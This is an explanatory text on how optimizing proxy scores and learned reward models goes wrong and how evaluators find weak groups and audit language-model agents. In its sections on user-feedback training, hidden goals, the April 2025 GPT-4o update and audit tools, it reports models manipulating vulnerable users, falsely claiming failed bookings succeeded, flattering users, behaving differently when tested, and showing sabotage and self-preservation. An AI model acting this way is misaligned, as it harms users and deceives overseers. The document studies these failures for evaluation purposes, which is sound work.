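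The main theorem gives conditions under which utility eventually falls below any chosen level. The feasible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, often because of diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so the damage in the running example is limited. If System A got every drug dose wrong, V would rise by 18 points, to 34%. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that optimization runs to completion, whereas developers usually stop earlier and revise their objectives.

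A proxy can also fail badly without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final one, which gives a large reward but is followed by a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy gives the intermediate goal one twentieth of the large reward. Staying there then earns more proxy reward on average than going on, so the best policy under the proxy never reaches the final goal, and its true average reward is −1.

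### Outputs move to where the evaluator errs

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that learns from human judgments to predict how good a reply is. They can check the reward model by its average error on a set of judged replies. This average is a weighted score whose regions are kinds of reply and whose weights are their shares of the set. A reward model can therefore greatly overrate a rare kind of reply and still have a low average error. Training then makes highly rated replies more common, so a kind that had almost no weight in the check can come to dominate the system's output.

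Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation. Its regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy, on a scale from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. If R is the true reward, R̂ the learned one and D the distribution of the data, the condition for a low error is

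E_D[|R̂ − R|] / range(R) ≤ ε,

where range(R) is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. The distribution D is safe, for a given ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model that meets this condition leads to a policy with regret below L. "Leads to" here means that the policy is optimal under R̂.

A summary on the forum LessWrong by Lukas Fluri, the paper's lead author, explains the results. If D gives every output in every situation some probability, then a small enough ε makes it safe. It is sufficient that

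ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range(J)/range(R)) × min D × L.

J is a policy's total reward over time, γ is the discount on later rewards, and min D is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and output. The terms before min D multiply to at most 1/√2. If the rarest combination makes up one in 1,000 of the data and regret must stay below 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00007 even in the most lenient case. The bound is provably tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much. Language models have so many possible replies that min D is far smaller than one in 1,000, and no developer could reach the required accuracy.

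When ε is fixed in advance, D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and its outputs together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can overrate only those outputs and be right about everything else, which makes the bad policy look best while the average error stays within ε. In some problems, no distribution is safe. If ε is 0.01 and there are 100 bad policies with no outputs in common, the outputs of at least one policy must make up 1% or less of the data, however the developer collects it. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can take many forms, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these forms will be very rare in the data.

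A reward model's expected error can be small even when optimizing its ratings causes a large loss. In a simple example, one output in 1,000 has a true value of 0 but a rating of 1. All other outputs have a true value of 0.5 and are rated correctly. The expected error is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001. A policy that produces only the overrated outputs has an average rating of 1 but a true value of 0, which is 0.5 less than the value of a policy that produces only the other outputs.

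### What regularization changes

To prevent such extreme shifts, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a method called regularization. A common penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the policy that best balances the rating against this penalty:

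new probability of output y ∝ old probability of y × e^(βr(y)).

Here r(y) is the rating, and β is the optimization pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. The table applies the formula to the example. In the last column, half of the ordinary outputs are worth 0.4 and half 0.6, and the reward model rates both correctly.

| Pressure β | Share of overrated outputs | Average rating | True value | True value if ordinary outputs vary |
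|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 64% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The last column is closer to practice, because most reward models can tell good ordinary replies from poor ones. Moderate pressure raises the true value by making the better replies more common. Under stronger pressure, the overrated outputs come to dominate. A developer who saw only the average rating would think the system was still improving.

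Fluri and colleagues prove that regularization does not remove the problem. A low enough error guarantees only that the trained policy has less regret than the starting one, provided the starting policy was not already the best under the true reward with the penalty. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, the data are unsafe if the outputs of a worst possible policy are rare enough in them. A similar result holds for training on human comparisons with a KL penalty, if every prompt has a bad reply that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

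In the table's example, rarity gives some protection because an overrated output's rating cannot exceed 1. If overrated outputs were one in a million, β would have to be about 28, instead of 14, before they made up half of all outputs. Fluri and colleagues set no such limit on ratings, so a large enough overestimate of a rare output can outweigh the penalty.

These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model with a low error can exist, but they do not establish how likely training is to produce one. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case and leaves open how much of the failure seen in practice is due to such models.

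Selection can do the same damage without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it rates highest. If one output in 1,000 is overrated, the chance that N answers include at least one such output is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, or 1% for ten answers, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. As N grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the ratings of the chosen answers remained high. The paper also introduced an alternative that limits how far the selection can stray from the model's usual answers, and its accuracy did not fall as N grew. A company that trains many versions of a system and releases the highest-scoring one is also doing best-of-N sampling, with systems instead of answers.

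### Harmful behavior toward a few users

Users can also be the evaluators, and only a few of them may make errors. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings.

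In one of the four settings, users told the chatbot about personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. The team varied the share of users who were exploitable, meaning that they gave good ratings to replies encouraging the harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from cues about their character. It gave them harmful replies while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else.

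This barely changes an average over users. With 2% of users exploitable, harmful replies would make up only 2% of the total even if every reply to those users were harmful, and a small random sample could miss them. The average user rating cannot show the problem either, because it is highest when each group gets the replies it rewards. Williams and colleagues also ran public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original.

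The team tried two remedies. It mixed general safety data into the training set, up to 75% of the total, which hardly reduced the harmful behavior but improved the results on the public tests. It also had language models filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in a setting where the chatbot books tickets, the model learned to talk users out of booking. Without the filter, it had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

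The users were simulated, which limits what one can conclude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote their backgrounds and was instructed to make the exploitable users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the exact difference between the groups did not matter, but real people may give weaker cues and less consistent ratings. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful advice. The team considered a trial with real users too expensive and ethically difficult, and instead cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions.

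There appears to be no direct replication with newer models. Related work shows that current models can use a person's vulnerability when given a reason to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to promote the option they would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, a customer who was short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant, instructed to promote the voucher, gave the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it.

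Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal. GPT-6.1-sol, the exception, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or financial strain to promote the goal. In the nine open-source models, the goal increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it was not an issue. Because the goal came from an instruction, the study does not show that training on user ratings would produce the same behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures manipulation in experiments with participants in the United States, Britain and India but does not test the effect of training on their feedback.

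User ratings may also miss manipulation that has already happened. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. The advisers made participants' odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times as high, yet participants still rated them as helpful.

Test results are even less informative if a model detects a test and behaves differently during it. Its behavior on the test cases then no longer represents its behavior on similar inputs outside the test, and adding more cases of the same kind does not help.

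### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users experienced a failure of this general kind in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favor agreeable replies.

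A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. The main signal rates an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the two weights add up to 1, the total reward favors the honest reply as long as the weight on user feedback is below 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. At 25%, the honest reply still wins, so a test of that weighting would reveal no problem. Moving another 5 percentage points of weight from the main signal to user feedback would make the flattering reply win.

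Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test cases, generally looked good, including those for behavior. A small user trial also suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions tracked it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

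The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to the training. If users tend to reward flattery, their ratings push the model toward it in training and then raise the flattering model's score in the trial. A useful check needs evaluators who make different errors, such as experts who look for sycophancy.

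OpenAI began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the model was clearly not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

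In the fuller account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Behavior problems could now block a release even if user trials went well. For some updates, it also planned to let volunteers try the model early and comment on it.

The cause is less certain than the failure of the checks. OpenAI wrote its account a week after the release and described no test that removed the new user-feedback signal while keeping the other changes, so that signal may have been the main cause or only one of several.

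### When qualities outside the score improve too

Optimizing an incomplete score can also improve qualities it leaves out. In METR's review of AI-written code, most of the gain from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality the tests did not measure. In the image studies by Miller and colleagues, models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also did better on unfamiliar data. Neither finding isolates the effect of optimizing the score, because the models also differed in other ways, such as training data.

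The formula used by Shapira and colleagues shows when to expect such gains. Let g be any quality of an output that the reward does not measure. Under training with a KL penalty,

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

with the covariance and expectation taken over the starting model's outputs. For small β, the right-hand side is approximately β × Cov(g, r). Light training therefore improves an unmeasured quality if the outputs with higher ratings also tend to have more of it. If replies with correct reasoning are usually clearer, for example, a reward for correctness will make replies clearer too.

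The same formula applies to a harm if g measures agreement with a user's false belief. If the reward model rates agreement higher on average than correction, light training makes agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues report that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and changed behavior in every configuration they tried. The effect also depends on how much the starting model's replies vary. If the model almost always corrects a particular false belief, light training has few agreeing replies to reinforce.

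A favorable correlation can stop helping as the pressure increases, because the factor e^(βr) gives more and more weight to the highest-rated outputs. A few badly overrated ones can eventually reverse the effect. In the last column of the table, the true value falls to 0.09 at a pressure of 20, even though its covariance with the rating is positive at the start. A correlation that a developer measures before training is therefore mainly evidence about the effects of light training.

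How the developer achieves a gain also matters. Teaching System A to read units correctly could reduce errors on both routine questions and drug doses. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this corresponds to a negative C₁₂, which means that work on one task makes the other easier. Shortening every reply might improve the answers to routine questions but remove the warnings that a dose answer needs.

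Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that raising the score on an incomplete proxy can still raise utility near the starting point. This holds if the proxy contains the attributes where a given amount of resources currently adds the most utility, and if the system reduces omitted attributes only as far as necessary. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement started low, so resources moved there added more utility than they took from diversity and well-being. This advantage disappeared when all four values reached 5. A designer who changed the proxy before then could keep raising utility, but would need to know which attributes mattered most at each stage.

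The operator can look for such a turning point with a measure that isn't used in training. For System A, this could be a set of 500 dose questions that the developer never sees, with a pharmacist judging each new version's answers. A set of that size would reveal a large rise in dose errors even if M barely changed. If the developer started choosing versions by their results on these questions, however, the set would become another target, and the operator would need new questions.

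## Finding weak groups in collected cases and in newly built ones

An operator can hold back 500 dose questions only if someone already suspects that drug doses are a weak point. Many weak groups have no name until someone finds them, and the methods for finding them differ mainly in the data they need to start. Some need a record of which group each case belongs to, while others need only cases with known right answers. If nobody has collected suitable cases, people or programs have to write them.

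### When the operator knows the groups

If the operator can sort conversations by region, the simplest method is stratified inspection. The operator examines a chosen number of cases from each region, however common the region is, and restores the true proportions afterwards:

estimate of M = Σᵣ wᵣêᵣ,

where êᵣ is the error rate among the examined cases from region r. Without this reweighting, equal numbers from each region would put System A's overall error at 18% instead of 4.9%. Replacing w with v gives an estimate of V from the same inspections.

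The table shows what the operator gets from 500 inspections of System A. Proportional sampling takes 450 routine questions, 45 long documents and five dose questions, while equal sampling takes about 167 of each.

| Standard error of | Proportional numbers | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on drug doses | 22 points | 3.8 points |
| M | 0.95 points | 1.4 points |
| V | 6.6 points | 1.4 points |

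M becomes less precise because it depends mostly on routine questions, which now get a third of the inspections instead of nine tenths. But V becomes nearly five times as precise. V is most precise when the number inspected from each region is proportional to vᵣ√(eᵣ(1 − eᵣ)), which means 161 routine questions, 98 long documents and 241 dose questions. Equal numbers are still a reasonable default here, because this rule requires the error rates that the operator is trying to measure and would lower the standard error of V only from 1.45 to 1.36 points.

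Sorting the conversations takes the most effort. If 1% of them concern doses, the operator has to sort about 17,000 to find 167. A filter that looks for drug names would be quicker, but it would miss a user who asks how many of the white pills are safe. Reweighting cannot make up for questions that have no chance of being inspected, so the operator would also have to examine a sample of the conversations that the filter rejected.

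### Slice discovery

When nobody has recorded the groups, a program can search for them. Researchers call a group of cases with a shared feature a slice, and they call the search slice discovery. The search needs cases that have known right answers and that the model has not trained on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that models often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few mistakes there reveal little about new cases.

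*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method for images and medical signals. First, a model trained on images with their captions, such as CLIP, turns every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP can also turn a phrase into an embedding, which is close to the embeddings of images that the phrase describes.

In the second step, a mixture model divides the cases into slices. It assumes that each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. If zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the evaluated model's prediction, the program looks for the slices Sⱼ that maximize

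Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

With γ = 0, the program would group images only by their content. A higher γ favors slices whose members also share a label and a prediction, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs that the model classifies as normal. If γ is too high, all mistakes of one type end up together even if the images have nothing else in common.

The third step describes the slice in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average for its most common class. This removes, for example, what all X-rays of collapsed lungs have in common and leaves what is specific to the slice. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases and picks the one whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result.

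To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one weak slice known in advance. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and 12-second recordings of brain activity. Each slice was weak for one of three reasons: it was rare in the training data, a misleading cue was correlated with the correct label, or many of its labels were wrong. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the top-ranked phrase Domino produced to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the reason for the weakness.

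Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices the researchers knew existed. A baseline that simply sorted images by correct label and prediction beat Domino's mixture model on slices with a misleading cue. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security.

#### Stricter tests

The Domino tests scored each method on the ten images it placed most confidently in a slice, so a method could score well without finding the rest of the slice. Plumb and colleagues set a harder test. They trained models to detect squares in simple computer-made images and mislabeled all training images of certain kinds, such as those with both a square and a circle. The models were almost always wrong on images of those kinds and about 99% accurate on the others.

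A group counted toward finding a blindspot only if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that blindspot. A method found the blindspot if those groups together covered at least 80% of it. For photographs of everyday scenes, the team lowered both thresholds to 50%. The table gives the average share of known blindspots that each method found.

| Method | Computer-made images | Photographs |
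|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the team's own method, first compresses the embeddings to two dimensions. All four methods did much worse on photographs, even with the easier thresholds. On the computer-made images, 2% to 9% of the groups they returned matched no real blindspot. The team could not calculate this figure for photographs, because nobody has a complete list of the blindspots of a model trained on real data.

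The methods found fewer blindspots when a model had several, partly because they merged different ones into one group. All except Spotlight were also worse at finding narrowly defined blindspots, which contain fewer images, so small groups that barely affect the average score are harder for them to find. Plumb and colleagues caution that blindspots made with wrong labels may differ from those that arise naturally.

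A group of images is of little use until someone recognizes what the images have in common. For *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 15 computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs and described where they thought an object detector failed. The researchers then measured the detector's accuracy on photographs that fit each description. A description counted as correct if accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 points lower than for that kind of object in general.

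Of the descriptions the researchers could check, 73% were correct for groups from Domino and 49% for groups from PlaneSpot. Even for random sets of the detector's mistakes, 35% were correct. Only the difference between Domino and the random sets was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% overall. The programs favor images that the detector got wrong, so they can leave out similar images that it got right. Three students saw each group, and in 30% of cases they gave three different descriptions. An operator who reads a list of mistakes and notices a pattern should expect the same difficulty.

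### Groups of questions for language models

Researchers still develop and use slice discovery methods for classifiers, but these methods do not transfer directly to systems that write text. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for differences between language models, notes that earlier methods dealt mostly with image classification and a few narrow language tasks. *CASPER* (2026), which selects groups of cases for retesting systems built on language models, notes that EDisa, an earlier method for text, works only for classification.

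*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by grouping questions instead of answers. A language model describes the ability each benchmark question requires. A program embeds these descriptions and clusters them, then keeps dividing the clusters until every branch ends in a single question. The language model also describes each cluster, producing a tree of named abilities.

The program looks at whether the evaluated model's answers were right only after this step. For each cluster, it uses a binomial test to check whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold chosen by the user. It reports a cluster only if the cluster and all of its sufficiently large subdivisions have accuracy significantly below it. So if a model does badly in algebra only because of abstract algebra, the program continues down the tree instead of reporting algebra as a whole.

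On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% at analyzing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues also placed new questions in the tree, and models generally scored below the threshold on those that fell into weak clusters. This check matters because their statistical tests do not correct for the number of clusters examined.

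Grouping by ability can miss a habit, such as misreading units, that causes errors in many branches without making any single branch look weak. The tree also contains only abilities that the benchmark tests, so a benchmark without dose questions has no branch for them.

A low result in a branch can also come from the evaluators' preferences. EvalTree found a group of requests in the Chatbot Arena votes on which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused, so GPT-4's low rank reflected their preferences more than a lack of ability.

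People can also help a program group errors. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) have an annotator confirm whether selected errors belong to the same slice. The most effective programs selected the errors they classified with the least confidence. On several slices of a toxic-comment dataset, they achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available information about slice membership. People had defined these slices beforehand, so the result is better evidence that the method saves labor than that it finds unfamiliar weaknesses.

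### Auditing a whole class of groups

Slice discovery is not guaranteed to find a weak group. Theoretical computer scientists have developed audits that provide this guarantee for every group in a class the auditor defines in advance. The class might contain every combination of age band, sex and drug, and its groups can overlap.

The guarantee concerns predicted probabilities. Suppose System A states a probability f(x) that its answer to question x is right, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The stated probabilities are multiaccurate with tolerance α if

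|E[1_g(x)(f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every group g in C,

where 1_g(x) is 1 if x belongs to g and 0 otherwise. In a group that makes up a share p of all cases, the average stated probability can then differ from the actual accuracy by at most α/p.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, also requires the stated probability to match the accuracy among cases in a group that share that probability. Suppose the system is right on 60% of dose questions but states 90% for half of them and 30% for the other half, with the same accuracy in both halves. Its average stated probability is 60%, so it meets the first requirement for drug doses. It fails the second because answers with a stated 90% are right only 60% of the time.

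Kim, Ghorbani and Zou developed a way to audit and repair predictions without examining each group in turn. A second program, the auditor, learns to predict the difference f(x) − y from the features of a case. Suppose it finds a function h, with values between −1 and 1, for which E[h(x)(f(x) − y)] is greater than α. Replacing f with f − αh then changes the average squared error by

−2αE[h(x)(f(x) − y)] + α²E[h(x)²] < −2α² + α² = −α².

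The squared error is at most 1 at the start and cannot fall below zero, so at most 1/α² such repairs are possible. With α = 0.01, that means no more than 10,000. The process then ends with no remaining violation that the auditor can find. (If a repair moves a probability outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest limit can only reduce the error.)

The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 212,000 cases with known outcomes are enough to measure the violation in 1,000 fixed groups to within 0.01, with 95% confidence for all of them together. A million groups would require about 350,000. But finding the worst group can take far more computation, and an auditor that uses a simple learning method may miss it.

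The definition also weights each group by its share of cases. If System A reports 96% confidence on every drug dose question and is right on 60%, its confidence is 36 points too high. Drug doses are 1% of use, so the violation is only 0.0036, and an audit with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass the system. Limiting the gap on drug doses to 10 points requires a tolerance of 0.001, which raises the maximum number of repairs to a million. The auditor could instead set a separate tolerance for the gap within each group, but would then need enough cases from every group, as in stratified inspection.

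The guarantee also doesn't cover groups outside C. Suppose C contains drugs and ages but not kidney function. If the stated probability is 36 points too high for the 10% of dose questions about failing kidneys and 4 points too low for the rest, the average error for drug doses is zero. The errors can cancel in the same way within every age band. Adding kidney function to C would reveal them, but only if kidney function is recorded in the data or the auditor can infer it from the question.

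Researchers have adapted the approach to images, where such records are often missing. According to Plumb and colleagues, the multiaccuracy method fits a linear model to a learned representation of each image. It can therefore find only groups that a linear rule can separate in that representation, and these groups may not have a simple description.

Correcting a system's stated probabilities does not make its answers more accurate. A system that states 60% confidence on every dose question and gets 60% of them right meets the requirement, yet it gives the wrong dose 40% of the time. But the operator would at least know which questions to send to a pharmacist.

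### Errors that the system makes with confidence

An unknown unknown is a case that a model gets wrong with high confidence, so a review of low-confidence answers will miss it. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for failures over groups of similar cases and divides the methods of searching for them into algorithmic, human and combined.

In a game called Beat the Machine, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid crowd workers to submit web pages that a classifier would get wrong, and paid more when the classifier was confident. The workers could search the whole web, not just pages that someone had already collected. Their choices depended on their ideas about the classifier and on the payment, so the share of errors among their pages was not an estimate of the classifier's error rate.

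Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) developed a method for finding errors among cases that the operator already has. It divides confidently classified cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence. An algorithm then chooses which group to draw the next case from, and a person supplies the correct label. This choice is a bandit problem, in which the algorithm has to balance returning to groups that have yielded many errors against trying groups it has sampled little.

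The benefit depends on how well the groups separate the errors. Suppose, as before, that 90 of System A's 9,000 confident answers were wrong, including 40 wrong answers to 100 dose questions. A program divides the 9,000 answers into 30 groups, one of which consists of the answers to the dose questions. Checking five answers in each group takes 150 checks and has a 92% chance of revealing at least one wrong dose. Checking the other 95 dose answers would then bring the total to 245 checks and find all 40 wrong doses. The same number of random checks would find two or three errors of any kind. If the program had spread the dose questions evenly over the 30 groups, the search would have little advantage over random checking.

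About 16% of the 245 confident answers checked were wrong, but the true rate among all confident answers is 1%. The search found so many errors because it concentrated on the worst group. A guided search can show that errors exist and where some of them are, but the operator has to account for how the search selected cases before estimating how common errors are.

### Cases that someone has to build

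If no collected case would reveal a weakness, an evaluator can ask people to write new ones. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected questions in October 2025 from students in a graduate AI course, who each proposed five that seemed easy for people but that leading models had failed. The team removed duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models solved easily, which left 235. The tasks include drawing a dog with five legs, counting objects and writing text of an exact length.

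Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 83% of the text questions correctly and 67% of those that combined text with an image. People had chosen these questions because models failed them, so the percentages are a poor measure of how often users meet such failures. The selection also put the models that the students tested at a disadvantage, because the collection contained questions those models had just failed. A later model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would seem to have improved.

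An LLM judge marked the answers using detailed solutions and could run code to check properties such as text length. On a sample of more than 100 answers, its marks matched people's on 96.6% of the text answers and 90.9% of the images. The judge was a Google model, and the team found no substantial evidence that it favored other Google models. These checks matter more when the judge's marks determine which failures an evaluator sees.

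Another way to build cases is to search for outputs that a metric overrates. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) did this for COMET, a program that scores translations and is trained on human ratings. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a translation model produces many versions Y of the same sentence and the program chooses

the y in Y with the highest (1/|Y|) Σ m(y, y′), summed over all y′ in Y.

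Here m(y, y′) is the metric's score for version y when y′ is the reference. The chosen version is the one closest on average to the others, as measured by the metric. If a certain kind of error barely changes the score, the chosen translations can still contain such errors, and reading those translations may reveal them.

Suppose one version of a medicine label is fluent but gives the dose as 50 mg instead of 15 mg, and another has the correct dose but is clumsy. A metric that deducts 0.01 for the wrong number and 0.03 for the clumsy wording will score the fluent version higher. Amrhein and Sennrich found this kind of weakness in COMET, which was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names in translations between English and German. Training it on additional artificial examples did not fully remove the weakness.

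Planted errors can reveal the same insensitivity, but the evaluator has to think of changing a number first. With decoding, the evaluator can find the error by recognizing it in the result. To attribute the error to the metric, the evaluator has to compare the chosen translations with ones that another method selected from the same model's output, because errors that appear equally often in both may come from the translation model. Decoding can reveal only errors that occur in at least one of the candidate translations.

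### Auditing agents

Language models can now write test scenarios and adapt them as a conversation develops. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses models this way. An auditor model starts from short instructions, called seeds, that describe a situation to explore, and holds a conversation with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript for problems such as deception. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reported that the first demonstration found problems in all 14 models tested.

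*AuditBench* (2026), an evaluation of auditing methods, shows how much selection such a search can involve. The study ran Petri's 106 default seeds three times for each model, with up to 15 turns per conversation, producing about 318 transcripts per model. A judge scored each transcript for concerning and bizarre behavior, and the investigating agent received the 50 with the highest combined scores. If 20 of those 50 showed real misconduct, that would show that the model can behave this way in situations the auditor created. It would not mean that the model misbehaves in 40% of the scenarios or in 40% of its ordinary conversations.

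Finding problems in every model is also weak evidence about which model is safest. With enough varied attempts, an auditor may find at least one failure even in a very reliable model. If a model fails independently in 1% of test conversations, it has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 318 conversations. A model that fails in 10% of them is almost certain to fail at least once. To compare the two models, an evaluator has to give them the same scenarios and count all the results.

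*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures one chosen behavior at a time. The researcher describes the behavior, the tool generates many scenarios, and a judge scores how often and how severely the behavior appears. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, the release included results for 16 models and four behaviors: excessive agreement with delusions, sabotage under instructions, self-preservation and bias in the model's own favor.

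Bloom's frequencies are more informative than a collection of alarming transcripts, but they describe only the scenarios it generated. If System A gives a wrong dose in 30% of generated conversations, its rate in real use could be much lower because most users ask simpler questions, or higher if users leave out details that the generated questions include. The 30% figure is a valid estimate for real use only if the scenarios represent what users ask, or if the evaluator can correct for the difference.

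#### How far the results depend on the judge

When failures are rare, a false alarm rate that seems low can still produce more false alarms than real detections. In an invented audit of 318 transcripts, three show a real problem. If the judge flags all three and also flags 5% of the harmless transcripts, about 16 of the 19 flagged transcripts are false alarms. People can read 19 transcripts, so false alarms do little harm if someone checks them. Problems that the judge misses are harder to correct, because nobody would normally reread the other 299 transcripts. Checking a random sample of those would show whether the judge misses a common kind of failure.

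Anthropic prompted models to show unusual behaviors and tested whether the tool Bloom could distinguish them from ordinary models. Rubinlake reports that Bloom succeeded for nine of ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, but a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so Bloom's failure to separate them was not an error.

Anthropic also compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, according to Joshua Berkowitz. With only 40 transcripts, the uncertainty range for that correlation is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The 0.86 is also slightly inflated because the model was chosen as the best of 11 on those same transcripts. A high rank correlation means that the judge orders transcripts much as people do, but it does not show how many false alarms a particular cutoff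 would produce.

An auditing agent also has a problem if the model recognizes the test and changes its behavior. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new seeds. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reported that Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in May 2026. The accompanying release, Petri 3.0, separates the auditor from the tested model so that researchers can adjust each independently. According to Anthropic, it also integrates Bloom.

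The new version has an add-on, Dish, that can use a model's real system prompt and the software it normally runs in. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) applies Dish to three programming tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The tested model runs inside the real tool, and the auditor intercepts messages between the model and the tool to control what the model sees. The paper reports that this narrows the gap in realism between audits and actual use, based on 12 hand-written seeds and 12 rephrased versions of them. Greater realism makes a model's behavior in a scenario more credible, but it does not measure how often the scenario occurs.

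### Confirming a weak group on fresh cases

A search through many groups will make some look weak by chance. If an operator tests 200 groups at the 5% significance level and none is really weak, about ten will still appear to be. The group that looks weakest is the most likely to have an exaggerated error rate, because the operator chose it for being extreme.

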